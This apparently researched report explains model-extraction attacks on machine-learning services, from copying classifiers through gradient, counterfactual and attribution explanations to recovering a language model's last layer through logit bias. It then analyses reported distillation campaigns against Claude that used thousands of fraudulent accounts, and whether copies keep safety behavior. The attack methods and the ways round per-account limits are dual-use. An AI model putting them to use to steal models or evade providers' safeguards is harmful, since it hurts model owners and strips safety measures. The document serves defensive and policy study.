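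Suppose the lender now explains each prediction by also returning the input gradient. For logistic regression, the slope of p along feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. At the average applicant, p(1 − p) is 0.235 and the gradient is (0.188, −0.282). Dividing the gradient by 0.235 gives the weights 0.8 and −1.2, and the log-odds give b as before. One query is now enough to recover the model, instead of three. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a logistic regression on images of 784 pixels takes 784 queries without gradients and one with them. The marginal leakage in the loan example is therefore large for a copier limited to one query and zero for a copier allowed three, who can recover the model without the gradient.

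A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The lender refuses the average applicant, whose probability is below 50%. The nearest point on the boundary between refusal and approval is (0.19, −0.29), which means slightly more income and slightly less debt. The boundary is a straight line, and the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, so these two changes are in the same proportion as the weights, 0.8 to −1.2. From this one counterfactual, the copier gets the boundary's direction and a point on it, which is enough to work out how the lender would decide every other application.

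It does not tell them the probabilities, since a model with weights of 8 and −12 and b = −5 has the same boundary but gives different probabilities. If the refusal came with its probability of 0.3775, the copier could also work out the scale of the weights. The argument also needs the counterfactual to be the nearest one by straight-line distance. Some services measure distance by adding up the changes in each feature. The nearest counterfactual then changes only debt, and the copier learns one point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Otto and colleagues, who recovered linear classifiers exactly from a few targeted queries, provided the service's counterfactuals are exact.

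### Gradients of neural networks

The gradient of a neural network changes from one input to the next, so a single one does not reveal the network. Milli and colleagues analyzed networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units multiplies the input by its own weights Aᵢ and passes on the result if it is positive. The network is therefore linear in patches, and within each patch the same units are active and the gradient is constant. At the border between two patches, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by that unit's contribution, wᵢAᵢ or its negative. Milli and colleagues find these borders along a random line by repeatedly halving the stretch in which the gradient changes. They then work out the signs from about 2h ordinary queries.

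The total number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A network with 100 hidden units and 784 inputs has 78,500 weights. Each single-number answer supplies one equation, so a copier without gradients needs on the order of 78,500 queries. A gradient supplies 784 numbers, which lowers the minimum to about 100 queries. The proof requires exact gradients. It also requires the weight vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so it doesn't apply to networks with more hidden units than inputs.

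Milli and colleagues tested larger networks experimentally. They gave the copier 10,000 unlabeled pictures and trained surrogates to match either the target's outputs alone or both its outputs and gradients. With a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same design took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients hardly helped when a ResNet-18 surrogate imitated a VGG11 target.

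The savings shrank from about a thousandfold for logistic regression to tenfold for the deepest networks. These models are small by current standards, and gradients may not save a copier as much on a large commercial model. The experiments also measured only accuracy, not fidelity.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) considers a copier who has no pictures to send. The copier trains a second network, the generator, to invent pictures on which the surrogate and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the target's output changes with each pixel. Without explanations, the copier has to estimate this by sending slightly altered pictures, but gradient explanations let the copier compute it exactly.

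In the setup that Miura and colleagues compared with, this saves only one query in seven, because most queries go into training the surrogate. The larger benefit of exact gradients is that they produce a better generator. After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 92.3% accurate with gradients and 80.6% without. Oksuz and colleagues, whose figures for the experiment differ slightly, report that reaching 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without. At Google's minimum price in 2016, that would be $1,250 instead of $10,000. The real cost could be higher, because some runs failed to train the surrogate, and Miura and colleagues restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries.

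Services often process gradients before showing them, to make the picture of important pixels less noisy. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found that a copier did practically as well with SmoothGrad as with raw gradients. According to Oksuz and colleagues, SmoothGrad also helped the MEGEX copier on two simpler image collections, but helped less on CIFAR-10. Smoothing gradients for readability therefore does not reliably protect the model.

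### Counterfactuals

Someone whose loan application has failed can do little with gradients, but a counterfactual suggests what to change. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested whether someone could also use counterfactuals to copy a model. One target was a small neural network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted that a 33-year-old professional earns less. In one counterfactual, she had a doctorate, capital gains of $33,703 and a 39-hour working week.

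The model gives the opposite answer for the counterfactual, so every query yields two labeled examples, one on each side of the boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues trained surrogates on both, and varied what the copier knew about the target's training data:

| Inputs the copier sent | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Real census records | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| Invented records, each feature drawn from its real distribution | 1,000 | 93–94% |
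| Invented records, each feature drawn evenly from its possible values | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Real census records, without counterfactuals | 8,059 | 81% |

The comparison in the last row is weak evidence of a large marginal leakage. In it, a copier with counterfactuals and no knowledge of the data did better than one with real records and eight times as many queries. Aïvodji and colleagues ran the same test on COMPAS records. Without counterfactuals, a surrogate with the target's architecture reached 71% fidelity, and the best of five other architectures reached 85% from the same 1,192 answers. The 14-point gap between surrogates with the same information suggests that some were poorly trained. With 1,000 counterfactual queries, both kinds of surrogate reached 92% to 94%. Counterfactuals probably helped, but by less than the headline comparison implies.

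Giving several counterfactuals per query helped the copier further. This is awkward for the owner, because refused applicants also need a choice of realistic options.

Counterfactuals can give away an entire decision tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an algorithm that relies on every question in a tree comparing one feature with a threshold. The nearest counterfactual to a given input lies just across such a threshold and so reveals it. The algorithm starts at the center of the input space, queries the target for the nearest counterfactual, splits the space in two at the threshold, and repeats this in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same answer, and that part is finished. Once all the parts are finished, the surrogate provably matches the target on every possible input. Copying the three-leaf loan tree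 this way would take at most five queries.

The method also works on random forests, because any forest is equivalent to a single tree. Khouna and colleagues trained forests of 5 to 100 trees on COMPAS data and copied them exactly with an average of 74 to 148 queries, although the forests had between about 490 and 9,150 nodes. The data had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so most of the nodes were redundant. With more features, the attack can take far more queries. Two thresholds on each of ten features can divide the inputs into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regions, and in the worst case the copier has to query every region.

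The proof of an exact copy also requires the service to return the nearest counterfactual within whatever region the caller specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely do this. Many use faster methods that find a close counterfactual but not necessarily the closest. The proof then no longer holds, but copying is still possible. When Khouna and colleagues trained surrogates on counterfactuals in the ordinary way, approximate counterfactuals usually worked better than exact ones, probably because they were more varied.

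### Feature attributions

A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. LIME takes its scores from a local surrogate. SHAP, another widely used method, averages how much a feature adds to the prediction when combined with different sets of the other features. Neither gives a copier the target's slope or a point on its boundary, so the copier has to use them less directly.

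*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses attributions to choose its next queries. The copier starts with a few examples of each class and requests an explanation for each example. It then changes the features with the highest scores, sends the altered examples, and trains a surrogate on all the answers. LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges and reports which range the input falls into, such as "humidity between 60 and 80", so the copier tries values just outside that range.

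In their later survey, Oksuz and colleagues report that 100 queries were enough to closely copy a logistic regression that diagnoses breast cancer. That model has 30 features, so a service that returned probabilities would have revealed it in 31 queries without any explanations. Complex decision trees required more queries and more varied starting examples. The attack failed on images because a single pixel's score gives too little information about what to change.

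AUTOLYCUS combines several ideas, and its results do not show which of them matter. To find out, Magara and colleagues replaced one component at a time and left everything else unchanged, as the formula for marginal leakage requires. They did this for all 30 combinations of six data sets and five types of target.

| What the copier used | What it replaced | Average change in fidelity (points) |
|---|---|---|
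| SHAP's ranking of features | Features picked at random | −0.2 |
| LIME's ranking of features | Features picked at random | −0.6 |
| Edges of LIME's ranges | Fixed steps from the current value | +6.7 |
| Edges of LIME's ranges | Edges computed from the copier's own data | −0.7 |

The last row covers only the 12 combinations in which the edges clearly helped. The rankings were useless on average, though they helped against some targets, such as decision trees that classify mushrooms. The edges were sometimes very useful, and raised fidelity by 41 points against a logistic regression that recommends crops. But they contain no information about the target. By default, LIME places them at the quartiles of a background data set, which a copier can estimate from their own data. One example of each of the 17 crops was enough to match the gain from the service's edges.

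The marginal leakage of the edges is therefore 41 points for a copier who knows nothing about the data and close to zero for one who has 17 examples. Between these extremes, the edges still help somewhat. When Magara and colleagues gave the copier examples of fewer than half of the classes, the service's edges were 5.4 points better than the copier's own.

Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that requests no explanations. It computes its own edges and also searches for the boundary between pairs of inputs that received different answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations, its surrogates reached 80.1% fidelity, while AUTOLYCUS reached 76.3% with LIME's full output and 69.6% when the service withheld the edges. An owner who tested only AUTOLYCUS would wrongly conclude that withholding the edges protects the model, because CUTPURSE doesn't need the service to provide them. However,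 CUTPURSE assumes that the copier receives probabilities and knows the target's model type, and it did slightly worse than AUTOLYCUS on data with only categorical features. The researchers do not extend their conclusions to neural networks or to other kinds of explanation.

Attributions can also help by giving the surrogate something to imitate, a use these experiments did not test. Image classifiers often come with heat maps that mark the important regions of a picture. Yan and colleagues trained surrogates on predictions alone and on predictions plus such maps within one design, which Oksuz and colleagues single out as a relatively clean comparison. The maps raised accuracy by 1.3 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, but by 9.3 on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100, which are harder. Although pixel attributions are a poor guide to the next query, a surrogate can still learn from them which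 parts of an image the target relies on.

### Five ways an explanation reaches a copier

An owner can't reliably stop all this leakage by switching off the explanation feature. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation, and switching off the feature reliably blocks only the most obvious one, where the service returns the explanation along with its answer.

Copiers with query access can also derive explanations themselves, for example by running LIME. Milli and colleagues describe how to estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time and recording how much the output changes. For a model with d inputs, this takes d + 1 queries, compared with one when the owner provides gradients. Withholding gradients would barely inconvenience someone copying a credit model with eight features, since each estimate takes only nine queries. It offers real protection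 when the input is a small color picture made up of 3,072 numbers, because each estimate then takes 3,073 queries. The estimate also depends on precise probabilities, so a copier can still use this method if the owner removes explanations but keeps returning those probabilities.

Explanations made for other people can leak, for example when a refused applicant posts the lender's letter online or an intruder steals stored reports. In the studies of this route that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, the attacker wanted the applicants' data rather than the model. Toma and Kikuchi, for instance, showed that an attacker with exact SHAP scores from a linear model can reconstruct the private input without error. Query limits do not prevent this, because the attacker does not have to request the victim's report from the service. The owner has to store and share such reports as carefully as the personal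 data they describe.

Developers and auditors with privileged access may see quantities that no public interface returns, such as how much each training record influenced a prediction. Finally, the owner may have published an explanation of the whole model, like the six-leaf loan tree, and switching off the interface cannot undo that.

### What a query count leaves out

The experiments above mostly measure the copier's effort in queries, but queries differ in how much computation they take and how much information they return. A service that offers LIME explanations may run its model thousands of times for a request that it records as one query. A gradient takes much less computation, but for a small color picture it contains 3,072 numbers, while a label is a single word. Magara and colleagues followed the AUTOLYCUS experiments in counting a prediction and its explanation as one query, so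 LIME explanations added nothing to their copiers' query counts.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend that studies report the number of requests, the size and precision of each response, the number of alternatives it contains and, where possible, the number of times the target model ran. What each response contains also matters when a provider sets limits. A daily quota that keeps someone copying the model from learning much from labels alone may be far too high once every response includes a gradient or three counterfactuals.

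Papers count queries differently and attack different targets, so their results do not give a single ranking of attacks. The table below instead ranks how much a copier can learn from a single answer under the conditions that suit the copier best, and includes probabilities for comparison.

| Signal | What one answer can reveal | Works best when | Reveals less when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient with a probability | All the weights of a logistic regression | The gradient is exact and the model is small | The target is a deep network |
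| Nearest counterfactual | The whole boundary of a linear classifier, or a threshold in a tree | The service finds the truly nearest one, for trees within any region the caller chooses | The tree uses many features with several thresholds each |
| Probability alone | One equation in the weights of a logistic regression | The service returns many decimal places | The service returns only labels |
| Approximate counterfactual | A second labeled example across the boundary | The copier can send realistic inputs | The copier has to guess what real inputs look like |
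| Heat map of an image | Which regions the surrogate should rely on | The task is hard, as with CIFAR-10 | The task is easy, as with MNIST |
| Edges of LIME's ranges | Quartiles of the background data | Features are numerical and the copier has no data | The copier has a few examples of each class |
| Ranking of features | Which features mattered for one input | The target is one of a few tree models | The copier does as well by picking features at random, as in most tests |

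## Estimating how many queries it takes to copy a language model

Making an exact copy of a logistic regression with d features takes d + 1 queries. For a language model, the number depends on what the copier wants to copy. A copier who receives enough scores can calculate some of the model's parameters, and researchers have counted the queries this takes. To copy what the model can do, the copier trains a surrogate on its answers, and published experiments have used from a thousand answers to over a million.

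### Recovering the last layer

To choose the next token, a language model first turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. Its last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it converts the hidden vector into logits:

z = W · g

The list of logits is much longer than the hidden vector. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, compute 32,000 logits from a hidden vector of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to recover parameters of commercial language models.

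Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The table shows its last layer and the logits it returns for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, g = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, g = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

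The copier sees only the fifteen logits. In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. For "ran", that is 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. The logits for any further prompt would also be a mix of the first two columns, so the copier can infer that the hidden size is two. On a real model, the copier keeps adding prompts until every new column is a mix of the earlier ones, which happens once the number of prompts exceeds the hidden size.

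The first two columns also reveal the last layer, up to a linear transformation. They equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the hidden vectors for prompts 1 and 2. No query can reveal that matrix, because a model with these two columns as its last layer, and with the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) for the three prompts, would return the same logits.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted the directions in which the logits vary by more than these errors could explain. For five of six open models, the count was within one of the hidden size. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a hidden size of 768, but they counted 757 directions and found that the model uses only that many dimensions.

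No company was known to return all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let callers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A caller could use this bias to bring four new tokens into the top five with each query, keeping the fifth token the same for comparison, until they had covered the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries. Each query can be only a few tokens long, so the attack was cheap despite the number of queries.

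| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the test. The company confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

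A competitor could do little with the result. The hidden size gives a rough idea of how large a model is, but the last layer is a small part of the network and cannot produce answers without the rest. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it, because those are not linear. They presented the attack as the first to obtain precise parameters from a deployed language model, and saw no immediate practical consequences.

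Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and their count stopped rising at between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the hidden size at 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up. They also showed that a copier who has recovered the last layer needs far fewer queries for each new prompt. In the five-token example, two logits of a new prompt are enough to calculate the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries needed for a complete output from about 25,000 to about 800. Complete outputs are the soft labels that make distillation more efficient, so this reduction matters more to a copier than the hidden size does.

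Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving the weakness in place. The set of outputs a model can produce identifies it almost like a signature, so customers could use that set to check whether a provider had quietly replaced or retrained the model.

Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces with defenses like those Carlini and colleagues had proposed. The proposals included removing the bias option, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Refusing that combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, since a caller can still adjust the biases and see which token ranks highest. Libon and colleagues note that by 2026 many providers had restricted log-probabilities because of the extraction risk, and few deployed models still returned them. This also affects auditors,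 because tests such as the one by Chlenski and colleagues need token probabilities.

### Why an ability has no fixed price

The algebra of the last layer does not help someone who wants to copy an ability, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. Libon and colleagues argue that the number of queries needed to copy an ability means little without a data budget and a description of the interface. They found that research on extracting language models usually gives only one number and assumes that the copier sends each prompt once.

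In practice, the prompt and query budgets differ. A copier with 5,000 good prompts and 20,000 queries can request four answers to each prompt and keep the best one. If it has 20,000 prompts but only 5,000 queries, it has to choose which prompts to send.

The interface varies between companies and changes over time. DeepSeek lets callers write the opening words of a reply, which can steer the model toward more useful answers. Anthropic used to allow this but removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic replace the full reasoning of some models with summaries. An estimate made through one interface may therefore be wrong for the same company's next model.

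Libon and colleagues do not count the copier's own computing, because a provider cannot limit it. That makes sense for testing a defense, but the number of queries needed also depends on the surrogate, since a copier who starts from a strong open model has less to teach it. It also depends on which ability the copier wants and how well the surrogate has to perform.

Queries to language models also differ in cost. Carlini and colleagues recovered ada's last layer for $4, using up to 20 million queries. A single query that returns an answer with its reasoning can produce thousands of tokens and cost more than many thousands of those queries combined.

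### Measured budgets

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT produced surrogates that imitated its style but had much less knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the surrogates' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The surrogates had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, but on tests of knowledge and skill they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more examples of the same kind hardly did.

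Later experiments used stronger starting models and answers that included reasoning, and the surrogates gained real ability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with six smaller models trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing. The surrogate with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, the method behind R1.

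DeepSeek owned R1, so this was not extraction. An outsider would have needed more than 800,000 queries to collect the same 800,000 samples, because DeepSeek generated several answers to many prompts and kept only the correct ones.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer samples. The researchers collected answers with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models for 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and of high quality. Their starting model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. It solved 15 after training on the selected 1,000 samples, 16 after training on all 59,000, and 11 after training on a random 1,000. The difference between 15 and 16 could be chance, so the other 58,000 samples added little that this test could detect. But the researchers had to collect all 59,000 answers before they could choose, so the size of the training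 set understates the number of queries by a factor of 59.

Sampling more answers per question did help Guha, Marten and colleagues raise a smaller model's performance in mathematics, programming and science. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), they ran over a thousand experiments on how to choose questions and answers. Their final set had 1.2 million answers, 16 for each of only about 75,000 questions. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters trained on this set solved 53% of the 2025 AIME problems, 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's surrogate of the same size. The extra samples explain only part of this difference, since the questions and the target also changed. The target was QwQ-32B, an open model that anyone can run without limits on queries.

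Resending prompts that the target model answered wrongly doesn't always improve the copy. In 2026, Libon and colleagues trained a surrogate model with 3 billion parameters on a target's answers to 5,231 school mathematics problems. When the target was undefended, resending those prompts made almost no difference to the surrogate, probably because the target had solved most of the problems on the first try.

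These experiments suggest that about a thousand well-chosen answers can bring out an ability that a strong starting model nearly has, and that broader gains take hundreds of thousands or more. They mostly measured mathematics, programming and science questions with answers that are easy to check. An agent that works on a large program for hours has to learn long sequences of actions, and these experiments don't show how many examples that takes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, says the company's own research found that distillation can significantly improve a model in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories had collected, but it gives no numbers.

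### The volumes that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic identified the laboratories mainly from account and network data.

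The average is about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), which a programmer who works with Claude every day could exceed within weeks. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges a day, the 24,000 accounts could still have sent all 16 million in a week. Stretching the campaigns over a year would have required a limit below two exchanges a day, and few customers would pay for such a service.

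Some accounts sent far more exchanges than the average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have sent thousands of exchanges, and a strict limit per account would have forced it to open more. This would have been an obstacle only if accounts were hard to get. Anthropic found that one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

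The September report gave much larger volumes:

| Laboratory | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
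| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

All of these figures are lower bounds. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. DeepSeek's exchanges in two weeks of July were 80 times its February total. The periods differ in length, so the totals cannot be used to rank the laboratories by how much they copied overall.

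SCSP, a US policy institute, gives a lower total of 44.8 million exchanges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). It uses Anthropic's February figures and a June disclosure that attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so one cannot add the two Alibaba figures. SCSP also notes that all of these numbers are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

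The later campaigns confirm that a limit per account mainly changes how many accounts a copier needs. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A limit of 100 a day would have required about 30,000 accounts, which would have been difficult but possible, since the June disclosure had already linked Alibaba to almost 25,000. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, too few for any practical limit to affect.

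An exchange also differs from a training sample. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of other answers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. A single agent task can involve dozens of exchanges, so 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer completed tasks.

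A laboratory can also obtain answers without sending queries itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up a service to resell access to American models under a different company name, apparently to collect its customers' conversations. A provider that counts only the queries it can trace to a laboratory will miss these conversations.

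### How much of the progress came from copying

Anthropic claimed in February that the accused laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, which their progress seems to undermine. But in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

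China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This defends the practice but does not address how much it contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusers have not measured the contribution either.

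The best evidence that the collected data contributed a lot to the laboratories' models is the effort they put into getting it. A company is unlikely to maintain thousands of false accounts and send millions of requests a day for data that does not help. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train three successive versions of its Qwen models. Published experiments show that such data helps, at least for smaller models. But none of this evidence shows how good the laboratories' models would have been without the data.

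Differences in computing power provide an indirect argument that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to imitation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. The argument depends on a claim by Epoch AI, a research group, that laboratories with less computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with more, since most of the important innovations came from laboratories with more. But imitation includes reading published papers and reproducing other people's methods, neither of which requires querying a model. The Just Security article, which calls for sanctions, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much any distillation campaign improved a model.

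The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It relies on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distill leading models, in some cases while avoiding detection. These papers are good evidence that the practice is deliberate and widespread, but American laboratories also distill models routinely, and the papers do not show how much any particular product gained from it.

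Skeptics think copying gives a model a useful start but doesn't take it very far. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan said that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations that American researchers recognize. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, says that answers from leading models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but are not the main source of progress.

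The February volumes support the skeptics in DeepSeek's case. Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4 model, while the figures for Moonshot and MiniMax suggested much broader use. The s1 experiment is a reason for some caution, because a thousand well-chosen samples had a large effect there, although on a narrow test and a much smaller model. Lambert was also writing before Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek, so the argument from low volume no longer works for DeepSeek's later models.

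US officials allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (Caixin Global, 2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15.

Given the dates, Moonshot could not have built K3 from Fable's answers, but it could have used them in the last stage of training, as the officials say it did. Two weeks is enough time to collect the data. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges, ten times the number of samples in the OpenThoughts set, took 14 days. Still, there is little public evidence for the allegation. According to Anthropic's September report, the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Claude Opus. The report describes only one attempt on Fable, which Zhipu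 made and abandoned.

On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap does not show whether Chinese laboratories copy American models, because a laboratory that copies will always be somewhat behind its target, but so will a laboratory that has fewer chips.

By SCSP's reading of the same index, the American lead was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Chinese laboratories therefore did most of their catching up before or around late 2024, the earliest date that the US agencies give for the campaigns. Unless there was a lot of earlier, undocumented copying, the campaigns cannot explain most of it. They could still explain how Chinese laboratories have kept up since then. SCSP says that the narrowing gap does not establish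 a cause, and that test results cannot separate a laboratory's own progress from gains through distillation.

Even a modest contribution from distillation could matter if it accumulates. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, at a time when AI is starting to speed up AI research. A company with better engineering assistants this year may build a better model next year without further copying. This is plausible, but it makes distillation's contribution even harder to measure, because later progress would look like the company's own.

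A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers. The accused laboratories could do this, but they have no reason to publish the result. New safeguards against distillation may provide a rougher test. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that its safeguards had, in early results, cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If copying is the main source of the laboratories' progress, they should now fall further behind. According to the technology blog Interconnected, losing access would probably be only a temporary setback, and mostly for the smaller independent companies. The result may be hard to interpret, though, because the laboratories can also learn from other models. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now strong enough to reduce the need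 for answers from Claude or GPT. Epoch AI estimates that such models have been only about four months behind the leading closed ones since January 2026.

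## Checking whether safety behavior is copied too

A surrogate that matches its target at programming may still answer dangerous requests that the target refuses. Developers protect a language model by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate filters that block requests or answers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls these model-level and system-level safeguards, respectively.

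Distillation cannot copy a filter, because the filter is a separate program whose workings never appear in the target's answers. At most, a copier could train the surrogate on the filter's error messages, which would teach it to refuse similar requests. The target's own refusals do appear in its answers, but a copier collects few of them. Someone who wants programming ability sends programming tasks, which the target almost never refuses, and will probably delete the few refusals because they teach no programming.

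Copiers can also choose which kinds of cautious behavior to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

If the data does contain careful answers to risky prompts, the surrogate learns from them. *Yes, My LoRD* (2024) describes surrogates trained on a target's answers to two collections of safety prompts. An automated scorer then rated the surrogates' answers for toxicity, insults, profanity and threats. Harmful content fell significantly with both ordinary imitation and the more elaborate training method the paper proposes.

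### What tests of released models found

Developers' statements about whether copies keep safety behavior differ in strength. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in February 2026 that copiers can reproduce abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". In the same month, Anthropic called copies "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but gave no measurements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, says that companies have released distilled models without "proportionally robust safeguards", a claim outsiders can test. Its example is Zhipu (Z.ai), which it accuses of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, also treats distillation as a safety problem, with particular concern for reasoning traces about cybersecurity.

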